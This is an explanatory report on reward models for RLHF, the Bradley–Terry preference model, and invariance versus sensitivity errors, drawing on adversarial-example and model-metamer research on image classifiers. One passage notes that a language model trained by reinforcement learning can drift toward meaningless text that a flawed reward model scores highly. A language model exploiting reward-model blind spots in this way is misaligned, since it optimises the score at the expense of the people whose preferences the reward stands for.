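# When small changes in a model's embedding space alter what people prefer: reward models, invariance errors and the validity of augmented preference labels

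## What does it mean for a change in an embedding to alter a human preference?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. The score, called the reward, is a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts. Human judges are too slow and expensive for either job, so people compare a limited sample of responses and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest.

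Most reward models compute the score in two steps. A language model turns the prompt and response together into an embedding, a vector of some thousands of numbers. A much smaller component, the reward head, then turns the embedding into the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the default design, in which the embedding is the language model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the head is a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The head's only input is this vector. One can therefore ask how the score changes when the vector changes slightly, and whether people's opinion of the response would have changed too.

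### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label that records which response people prefer. Labellers usually see the responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. Some scales allow ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

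To get from such comparisons to a score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so a reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a reward of 3.7 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs.

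*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the same formula from a model of how people choose. Each annotator has a private utility for each response. At the moment of choice, random noise shifts each utility, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry probability. But annotators differ in their utilities, and training fits the pooled probability, which is the average over annotators of the chance that each one picks A.

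In their notation the reward model is

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)),

with x for the prompt, y for the response, φ for the step that computes the embedding and g for the reward head. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, use the same structure with a small multilayer network as the head. People's utilities depend on x and y directly. The reward depends on them only by way of φ, and this asymmetry is where the trouble starts.

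### Four outcomes of one change

To call a reward wrong, we need a judge whose answer counts as right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, calls this judge the labelling oracle. The oracle is a function that returns the true label of any image, or a "garbage" label if the image shows nothing that people can classify. In the paper's experiments, a panel of humans serves as the oracle.

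The oracle for preferences needs more careful definition than the one for digits. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book warns that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can become intransitive when the choices are complex, so "what people prefer" is too loose a standard. The oracle here is a specified group of people answering a specified question. Rheumatology nurses asked "Which reply is safer to follow?" are a different oracle from crowd workers asked "Which reply do you like better?", and the two groups may well disagree. We also need a convention for when members of a group disagree. The simplest is that the preference changes when the pooled probability crosses one half. Under that convention, an edit that lowers support for A from 90% to 55% does not change the preference, even though it changes many people's answers.

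Suppose people and the reward model both rank response A above response B, and someone then alters B. The reward model makes an invariance error if people's preference reverses but its own ranking does not, and a sensitivity error if its ranking reverses but people's preference does not. Both terms come from work on image classifiers, where the errors concern an image's label rather than a ranking.

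An embedding with two coordinates is enough to show all four. Let the reward be the first coordinate, and let people's utility be the first coordinate plus three times the second. Response A is at (1.0, 0.2), so its reward is 1.0 and its utility is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Response B is at (0.8, 0.1), so its reward is 0.8 and its utility is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A has both the higher reward and the higher utility. In the table, B moves while A stays fixed.

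| B moves to | Reward of B (A has 1.0) | Utility of B (A has 1.6) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.2 | Neither ranking changes |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 1.1 | 2.3 | Both rankings reverse |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 2.0 | Invariance error |
| (1.1, 0.0) | 1.1 | 1.1 | Sensitivity error |

If we read the utilities as Bradley–Terry scores, people choose B 60% of the time at (0.8, 0.4), while the reward model gives A a 55% chance of being preferred. At (1.1, 0.0), people choose A 62% of the time, while the reward model gives B a 52% chance. These errors look small as probabilities, but a system that keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts ignores the margin, so it would always discard the response that most people prefer.

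The move to (0.8, 0.4) stays within a level set of the reward, the set of all embeddings that receive the same score. Here the level set is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 0.8. With a linear head on a real embedding, it is a hyperplane, so if the embedding has 4,096 entries, the reward stays constant along 4,095 independent directions. A good reward model must have large level sets, because responses differ in many ways that people don't care about. An invariance error occurs only if people's utility varies along the level set by enough to reverse a comparison.

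A change in the score is likewise no error in itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026)

 contains a simple case. Its reward model, built on the language model Qwen3-32B, scores answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" receives the highest score. Appending "GA", which turns the Italian capital into a town in Georgia, lowers it, as people would presumably wish. The padded but correct "It is Rome" also ends up below the bare answer. That drop becomes a sensitivity error only if it carries "It is Rome" below some rival answer that people still rank lower.

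### People judge texts

The two-dimensional example defines utility, for convenience, as a formula over coordinates. A researcher who perturbs an image can show the result to a person, because any grid of pixel values displays as a picture. People cannot read embeddings, so a change in an embedding can alter a person's preference only if some text corresponds to the changed embedding. Whether such text exists depends on how the change came about.

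In the simplest case, someone edits the text and this changes its embedding. For example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis might ask how to take methotrexate and get a correct response that says to take it once a week. Changing "week" to "day" would make any informed oracle reverse its preference, because the advice would now be dangerous. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the British medicines regulator (MHRA, 2020) counted 11 British reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020, and noted that some overdoses were fatal. Changing "once a week" to "one time per week" alters more of the text but should alter no one's preference. For a different patient, changing "week" to "day" can be a correction, because some cancer regimens require daily methotrexate. This is a good reason to compute the embedding from the prompt and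 response together.

One can also start from an embedding and ask which texts map close to it. They may be an original and its edited copy, or two responses with few words in common. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard language models with randomly drawn starting weights give two different texts different last-token vectors with probability one, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. The paper also reports no collisions among the vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in any model tested. But different vectors can still be close. With a linear head, the gap between two rewards is at most the distance between the embeddings times the length of the head's weight vector. Two texts with nearly the same embedding therefore get nearly the same reward, unless the weights are large, however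 strongly people would prefer one to the other.

A small change in an embedding could plausibly alter a preference when two answers differ only in a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 text-embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. A model succeeded if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. The models succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are used for search and retrieval and are trained differently from reward models. The test also measures each answer's distance from the question, so a failure does not prove that the two answers are close to each other. The result does suggest that distances between embeddings can carry little usable information about a number that decides which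 answer is correct.

The remaining possibility is a vector that no text produces. A language model has a finite vocabulary and accepts texts up to a finite length, so its texts yield only finitely many vectors in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call everything in between "holes". They prove that, for standard architectures, adding a randomly drawn shift to a text's vector has zero probability of producing exactly the vector of any text. An embedding is realised if some text produces it and unrealised otherwise. The distinction matters in practice because Tao and colleagues, among others, make synthetic preference pairs by perturbing embeddings without writing any text.

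No human preference exists for an unrealised embedding, because there is no text for people to judge. The garbage label of Tramèr and colleagues is different, since people give it to an image after looking at it. People can have a preference about an unrealised embedding only after somebody attaches a text to the vector, such as the text with the nearest embedding or the output of a decoder trained to generate text from vectors. Two such rules may attach different texts to the same vector, and people may rank those texts differently. In the worked example, the claim that people prefer B at (0.8, 0.4) is a fact about people if a response has that embedding. Otherwise, the utility of 2.0 is an extrapolation from a formula.

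Unrealised embeddings may still be useful for training. The theorem rules out an exact match with a realised embedding, but it doesn't establish how close the nearest one is. An unrealised embedding may be so close to a realised one that the reward head gives both practically the same score. Its preference label is then a reasonable guess about a text that nobody has read.

### How small is a small change?

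The two errors in the example result from moves of almost equal length, 0.30 for the invariance error and 0.32 for the sensitivity error. If we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by ten and divide that coordinate's weight in the utility formula by ten, every text keeps its reward and its utility. But the move for the invariance error now measures 3.0 and the move for the sensitivity error 1.04, so the shorter move has become the longer one.

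Real models differ in scale similarly. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the smallest final-layer distance between any two texts was 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 in Phi-4-mini-instruct. A step of length 1 is therefore longer than the distance between the closest two texts in the Llama model, but only about a ninth of that distance in the Phi model. This is why a radius means very little without the model and scale it applies to.

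Choosing a better distance measure helps less than one might hope. Counting edited words makes the methotrexate change tiny. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, which removes the problem of overall scale but does not ensure that distances reflect meaning. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested it on physical quantities, where the true distances are known. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. Across 24 models, cosine similarity ranked pairs of distances correctly 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Learning a separate weight for each coordinate might have recovered information that cosine similarity blurs, but it raised accuracy on held-out items only from 67% to 68%. These too are text-embedding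 models, and a reward model's embedding could be better or worse.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. They show that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since it could be used to classify by nearest neighbour. The distance in the example fails the corresponding condition for preferences, because the move of 0.30 reverses what people prefer and the longer move of 0.32 does not. A researcher who reports a "small" perturbation has measured its length under a chosen distance. It would be more informative to compare that length with how far the same model's embedding moves under rewordings that people have judged equivalent, though even a shorter move can be in a direction that affects preferences.

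## How can a model's output stay fixed while the image changes for people?

Invariance errors are easiest to study in image classifiers, because anyone can say what an altered picture shows. Most earlier research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) concerned sensitivity errors, usually from changes too small for people to notice. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead looked for changes that are obvious to people but leave the network's output unchanged.

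### Pre-images

A classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. The last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The pre-image of an image at some layer is the set of all inputs that produce the same activations there, which this report has so far called a level set. Jacobsen and colleagues define pre-images for any layer, for the logits and for the final decision. These sets are nested because two images with the same activations at one layer have the same activations at every later layer, and therefore the same logits and predicted class.

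Like a reward model, a good classifier needs large level sets, meaning that many inputs share the same output. A perturbation is *semantic* if it changes the oracle's label and *nuisance* if it does not. An invariance-based adversarial example is the result of a semantic perturbation that stays inside the level set, so that o(x) ≠ o(x\*) while G(x) = G(x\*). Here x is the original input, x\* is the perturbed input, o is the oracle, and G is a layer, the logits or the decision.

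Whether a misclassified image counts as an invariance error or a sensitivity error depends on which image was altered to produce it. Suppose people see a terrier and the network predicts "goose". This is an invariance error if someone made the image by altering a photograph of a goose, but a sensitivity error if they made it by altering a correctly classified photograph of a terrier.

A toy problem in which the correct label is always known shows how a classifier can be too invariant and still reach perfect test accuracy. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, and the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on, so changing the radius is semantic and rotating the point is nuisance. Jacobsen and colleagues described a classifier that computes the radius from all coordinates except the last. In 100 dimensions, one coordinate accounts on average for 1% of a point's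 squared length, so a point at radius 10 appears to be at about 9.95, which is easily distinguished from radius 1. In their test, this kind of classifier reached perfect accuracy. But an adversary can increase the last coordinate of any point on the inner sphere until the point lies on the outer one, without changing the classifier's output. After such a shift, accuracy fell to chance.

### Swapping the part that the classifier does not use

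Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, and there is no practical way to list what they have discarded. Jacobsen and colleagues got around this by building a network that discards nothing before its final step. Their fully invertible RevNet has as many outputs as inputs, and each of its layers can be run backwards. A few of the outputs serve as the logits, and the rest have no influence on the classification. For a 784-pixel image and ten classes, there are ten logits and 774 other outputs.

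Suppose we run a photograph of a cat through the network and keep its logits, then run a photograph of a ship through and keep its remainder. We join the two into one output vector and run the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the cat's logits, and therefore the cat's probability for every class, but the procedure does not dictate what it looks like. If the logits held everything that makes a cat recognisable, the image should show a cat, perhaps with the ship's lighting or background.

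The images looked like the image that supplied the remainder, both for MNIST (handwritten digits) and for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The procedure, which the paper calls metameric sampling, could produce an image with almost any visible content for any set of logits. On the spheres task, too, points could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction of a trained invertible network with 100% accuracy.

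The invertible network has an unusual architecture, but it was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two standard networks. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards. They took the logits of one image as a target and altered a different image over 3,000 gradient steps to shrink the mean squared difference between its logits and the target, with no limit on how far the pixels could move. The resulting logits matched the target only approximately.

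The paper reports no experiment with people, so readers must judge for themselves whether the images look like ships rather than cats. That seems acceptable for pictures this clear. The swapped images are also not natural photographs. They would follow the distribution of real images only if the logits and the remainder were statistically independent, and they aren't. The finding therefore concerns constructed inputs, and the model may still be accurate on ordinary photographs.

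### Why ordinary training allows this

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that this objective gives a network no reason to use all the relevant information. Write I(a; b) for mutual information, the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Let y be the label, s the logits and n the remainder. Since the invertible network loses nothing,

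I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

Minimising cross-entropy increases I(y; s). Once the logits are enough to predict the label on the training images, the last term is zero and I(y; s) cannot increase further. The remainder may still hold a second, unused copy of the same information. This happened on MNIST, where a separate classifier trained only on the remainder had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits.

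The proposed remedy adds an opponent. A second classifier, q, learns to predict the label from the remainder, while the network learns to classify well from its logits and to make q fail:

minimise over the network, maximise over q: −log p(y | s) + log q(y | n).

Another term encourages the logits and the remainder to be independent. Ideally, the remainder contains no information about the label, so swapping remainders can change a digit's style but not its identity.

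The accompanying theorem needs three assumptions. Training must have succeeded completely, so that I(y; n) = 0. When an adversary shifts the distribution of images, the remainder n must not become more informative about the label. The shift must also not create synergy, meaning that knowing n must not make s more informative about y than s is alone. The chain rule then gives I(y; x) ≤ I(y; s) on the shifted images. The reverse inequality always holds because s is computed from x, so the two are equal. (The theorem as printed equates I(y; s) with the information in the *training* images, but the proof only gives equality with the information in the shifted ones.) If the logits contain all the information about the label, some function of them could classify the images correctly, but the trained network's own predictions may still be wrong.

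The first assumption did not hold exactly in the experiments. After training with the new loss, a fresh classifier could still predict the digit from the remainder with an error rate of 27.7%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits. The new loss did reduce errors in two tests. In one, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit in each training image, and that pixel was missing at test time. The invertible network's error on the test images was 57% with ordinary cross-entropy and 35% with the new loss. In the other, background textures revealed the digit, and error fell from 74% to 60%. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss only on variants of MNIST.

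### Paths along which the prediction hardly changes

Metameric sampling produces isolated images. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* whether a continuous path could connect a photograph to a blind spot without leaving the level set. Their method works on any network with usable gradients. The output is constant along a curve inside a level set, so its rate of change is zero. That rate equals the inner product of the gradient and the direction of travel, so the direction must be perpendicular to the gradient.

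Suppose the source image shows a goose and the target image a Scottish terrier. At each step, the algorithm takes the difference between the target and the current image, subtracts the part that lies along the gradient, and moves the current image by 1% of the remainder. Because the level set curves, the probability of "goose" may drop slightly, so the algorithm restores it with a small step along the gradient. The algorithm stops if that probability falls more than 0.2 below its starting value, and otherwise runs for 400 steps.

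Balasubramanian and colleagues applied this to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five random targets from other classes. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images were nearly identical to their targets, with an average structural similarity of 0.990, where 1 means identical. Yet the network's average probability for the source class was 0.96 along the straight line from source to final image, compared with 0.99 at the source. Average probability dropped to 0.56 over triangles spanned by a source and two of its final images, so the level set does not fill the space between these lines, which is why the paper describes it as star-like. A vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, gave similar results along the straight lines.

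The evidence that the final images resemble their targets comes from image metrics and a handful of pictures, again without a test on people, though differences this small leave little doubt. On average, the most altered pixel value in a final image differed from the target by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image is therefore also a conventional adversarial example, a terrier with a barely visible perturbation that makes the network predict "goose", except that the traversal reached it by starting from the goose image. The traversal also provides a path between the two images along which the network's output stays nearly fixed. When the same group made adversarial examples by a standard attack and drew a straight line from each to a genuine image of the predicted class, the median probability of that class fell almost to zero in between.

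### Stimuli that match a layer and look like nothing

In colour science, metamers are lights with different spectra that look identical because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* and, unlike the work above, tested the resulting images on people. To make a model metamer, they recorded the activations that a natural image produced at a chosen layer, then adjusted a white-noise image by gradient descent until its activations at that layer matched. They accepted a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the original's than those of random pairs of natural images were to each other, and if the model assigned both images to the same class.

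If people shared the model's invariances, they would recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog. In the main experiments, 22 people saw images from five standard networks and 21 saw images from five networks trained on larger datasets. They sorted each image into one of 16 categories. They did well on metamers of early layers, partly because these closely resembled the original. Recognition declined for later layers and approached chance at the latest ones, where many of the images looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently seeing some other object, as they would with the ship that has a cat's logits. In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, the oracle's label for these images has changed from "dog" to "garbage".

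Networks trained without class labels failed in much the same way. So did two speech networks, in a test where 20 listeners tried to identify their metamers from among 793 words. Cross-entropy and class labels therefore can't fully explain the failures. The method needs only activations to match, not a classifier.

Nor do the invariances seem to follow from the task. If recognising objects required them, other networks trained to recognise objects would share them and would classify each other's metamers correctly. Mostly they did not: other models generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. The metamers that other models recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances on top of those the task demands. (Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise,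 though never as easy as natural images.)

This suggests matching an image to several networks at once, since a change that one network tolerates by accident should register in another. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers for sets of three or four networks, switching from one network to the next every ten steps. Other networks classified the late-layer metamers correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The gain was clear for convolutional networks, which process images starting from small local patches, but sets of ordinary transformers still produced poor metamers.

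This supports the view that much of the excess invariance is model-specific, but about 25 other networks did the scoring, because networks and people had agreed in earlier tests. That agreement may not extend to new kinds of metamers. One group of transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks recognised poorly. Combining models also does not remove an invariance that all of them share.

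In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) again tested people on images generated from single networks, but required a looser match. Instead of fixing a whole layer, their method tries to preserve the activation of one unit, such as the output for "cup", while pushing the image as far as possible from a reference, measured either in pixels or in the activations of an intermediate layer. Twenty-five people sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. For a standard ResNet-50, they recognised images pushed away in a late layer more often than images pushed away in pixels. So how strange a network's invariances look to people depends partly on which of the activation-preserving images they are shown.

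If a search finds only harmless variation, that is weak evidence that the model has no other invariances. In *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers*, Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues (2026) generated metamers for a simple model of early vision. Metamers grown from two different samples of noise looked the same, which would suggest that the model's invariances are narrow. But when the researchers rewarded the search for making the two images differ, it found metamers with plainly different brightness and texture.

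### From images to rewards

Much of the mathematics applies unchanged to reward models. The perpendicularity argument holds for any differentiable function with a single output, such as a reward. If the reward head is linear, with weight vector w, the swap is simple arithmetic. The component of an embedding along w determines the reward, so combining that component from response A with the remainder of response B's embedding gives a vector with A's reward. This vector is at a distance of |r(A) − r(B)| / |w| from B's embedding. Matching one reward is a much looser constraint than matching 1,000 logits, so the single-unit experiments of Tausani and colleagues are the closest parallel.

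The argument about cross-entropy partly applies to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is itself a cross-entropy with the difference between two rewards as the logit. If the longer response won every comparison in the training data, a model could fit the labels from length alone. Real preference labels are noisier, and no single cue predicts them as reliably as a planted pixel predicts a digit, so a model can still lower its loss by using other information. Using a quality lowers the loss least when that quality usually accompanies a cue that is easier to learn.

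Images of a goose and a terrier have different correct labels whatever else is in the dataset, but a response has no correct reward, so identifying an invariance error in a reward model still requires a rival response, as in the two-coordinate example. People also agree far more about whether an image shows a terrier than about which of two decent answers is better, so a preference experiment needs more judges per item than the image experiments above.

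Text is the larger obstacle. There may be no text that produces the swapped embedding, and one cannot take a 1% step from "week" to "day". Discrete inputs can still be searched. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers of networks of linked items whose features are all zeros and ones. They adjusted continuous numbers and rounded them before each pass through the model. But any pattern of zeros and ones was a valid input there, while most strings of tokens are gibberish. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost never share a last-token embedding, so a search also has to accept near-matches or match only the reward.

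Finding gibberish that gets the same reward as a good reply can still be useful. A noise-like image has no correct answer among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but people can compare a meaningless string with a good reply, and they would prefer the reply. If the two had the same reward, the reward model would rank the string above every reply that scored slightly lower. This error matters little to someone choosing between two fluent drafts, but it matters more in reinforcement learning because the language model can drift towards any text that scores well.

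## Does training for robustness make a model ignore changes that matter to people?

The searches for metamers put no limit on how far an image could change. Work on sensitivity errors usually sets one, assuming that a small enough perturbation cannot affect what people see. Developers then train a classifier to keep its answer under every perturbation within that limit. But if one of those perturbations turns a 3 into a 5 for human viewers, a successfully trained classifier still outputs 3. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens, even in a classifier with mathematically proven robustness.

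### Two errors within one radius

The length of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4 may shift every pixel by up to 40% of the range.

Let f be the classifier, O the oracle, x an image that f labels correctly, and ε the chosen radius. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example x\*:

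- It is a sensitivity example if f(x\*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.
- It is an invariance example if f(x\*) = f(x), O(x\*) ≠ O(x), O(x\*) is not the garbage label, and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition of a sensitivity example does not involve the oracle and relies on the assumption that every perturbation within ε preserves the true label. If that is false, the definition can count a correct answer as a failure, such as when the image has become a 5 and the classifier now outputs 5. The definition of an invariance example requires the oracle and excludes noise-like images that people cannot label. It also requires a bound on the perturbation's length. Under the unbounded definition of Jacobsen and colleagues, an attacker could start from an 8 and substitute any ordinary digit that the classifier misreads as an 8.

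The usual way to reduce sensitivity errors is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm looks for the perturbation within ε that most increases the classifier's loss on a training image, and the classifier then trains on the perturbed image with the original label. This assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. A researcher who perturbs an embedding and copies the old preference label makes the same assumption. Certified training also produces a proof that, for a given share of test images, no perturbation within ε changes the output.

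### Why no radius avoids both errors

Suppose the distance is misaligned with the oracle at x. This means that some image x₁ has the same label as x but is further from x than x₂ is, where x₂ is the nearest image with a different label. We write ε\*(x) for the distance from x to x₂.

If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), training does not constrain x₁, and the classifier may get it wrong, which is a sensitivity error. If ε is larger than ε\*(x), a classifier that meets the training objective must give x₂ the same label as x, which is an invariance error. When ε lies between the two distances, such a classifier must get x₂ wrong and may also get x₁ wrong.

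The two-coordinate example from the first section works the same way. Response B starts at (0.8, 0.1), and the shortest move that reverses people's preference is just over 0.16 long. If a developer trains a reward model to keep its ranking for all moves of B up to 0.32 long, this prevents the sensitivity error at (1.1, 0.0) but forces the invariance error at (0.8, 0.4). If the limit is reduced to 0.15, the training no longer forces an invariance error, but it also no longer prevents the sensitivity error.

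Finding a better distance is difficult, because an aligned one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one stored example of each class to label every input correctly, because the example from the correct class is always the closest (Lemma 4 of the paper). Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

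The argument also applies to preferences if we treat a prompt with two responses as one input and the preferred response as its label. With an aligned distance between such inputs, we could predict every preference correctly from two labelled comparisons, one for each label. We should not expect the Euclidean distance between embeddings to make this possible.

The lemma does not rule out a radius so small that no label changes within it. But this radius would have to be smaller than the lowest ε\*(x) of any input, and finding that value requires the oracle. The radius may also be too small to cover many harmless rewordings.

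Evidence from text embeddings suggests that this is a practical problem. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds, found that reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons. The restatements moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. The paper attributes this to how people write, since one inserted word can reverse a sentence, while a restatement usually replaces many. When the design took word overlap into account, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings therefore do reflect negation, but a radius limits total movement regardless of its cause, so a one-word reversal can fit inside a radius that excludes a faithful paraphrase.

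*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has an example from the embedding model SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore accept the negation and reject the near-synonym. Both works concern general text embeddings, so the figures may differ for reward models. But a researcher who picks a radius for a reward model's embedding needs evidence that preferences stay the same within it.

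### Forty people and some altered digits

To test whether label changes occur within the radii that robustness research uses, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, their algorithm searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It did not use any classifier. For the ℓ0 attack, it grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters and tried copying only some of them into the original, since a few strokes are often enough to turn an 8 into a 3. It then used a generative model to select the most convincing candidate. Successful images differed from their originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average. The ℓ∞ attack blended the digit towards its match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the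 limit.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who judged an image agreed on a label other than the original one. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Attack | Images whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
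| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At the same radius, the result was 37% or 88% depending on the search. The automated attack missed many of the label changes possible within that radius, so a failed search does not establish that a radius is safe.

For the ℓ0 attack, the paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107 out of 100. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, but its table also gives 55% for new labels. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, it gives 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The higher figures probably count every image for which the most common answer changed, a looser criterion that both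 papers use to test classifiers. Many images changed label within the radius on either count.

### What the robust classifiers answered

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the images that people had relabelled and counted how often each one gave the new label. The table lists the undefended network and three of the five defended ones. Binary-ABS rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image, ℓ0-Sparse is designed to resist changes to a few pixels, and the last model went through adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. An asterisk marks images outside the limits a defence was designed for.

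| Classifier | ℓ0 images | ℓ∞ images, 0.3 | ℓ∞ images, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%\* | 27%\* |
| Adversarial training | 56%\* | 0% | 16%\* |

Binary-ABS rounds pixel values before classifying an image, which erases most adversarial noise. The rounding also erases a faint stroke with a brightness of 0.4, even though such a stroke can change which digit a person sees.

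All the defended models did worse than the undefended one, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The middle column is based on only about 21 images. The workshop paper also had an undefended baseline that matched people on just 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly below two of the defended models, so the result depends partly on which undefended network is used. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a single architecture at a range of radii. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and training at an ℓ∞ radius below 0.1 was enough to make a network more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one.

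The excess invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above. The training did not protect it against sensitivity attacks at 0.3, where it classified only 6% of images correctly.

One certified classifier has a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, it gave the original label for 96%. It agreed with people on 63% of them in the paper's results section but 60% in its introduction, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the labels of the unperturbed images, which people no longer accepted for most of the hand-made images.

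### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

A classifier can be this invariant and still score well on ordinary test images, partly because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits that are nearly black and white. The altered digits are legible, but images like them hardly ever occur in the training or test data, so almost no example in either set shows that the classifier is too invariant.

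The classifier also needs some feature that predicts the label even under large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. One likely example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is fairly predictive of the digit 8 in MNIST but should be only weakly related to whether a digit in general is an 8.

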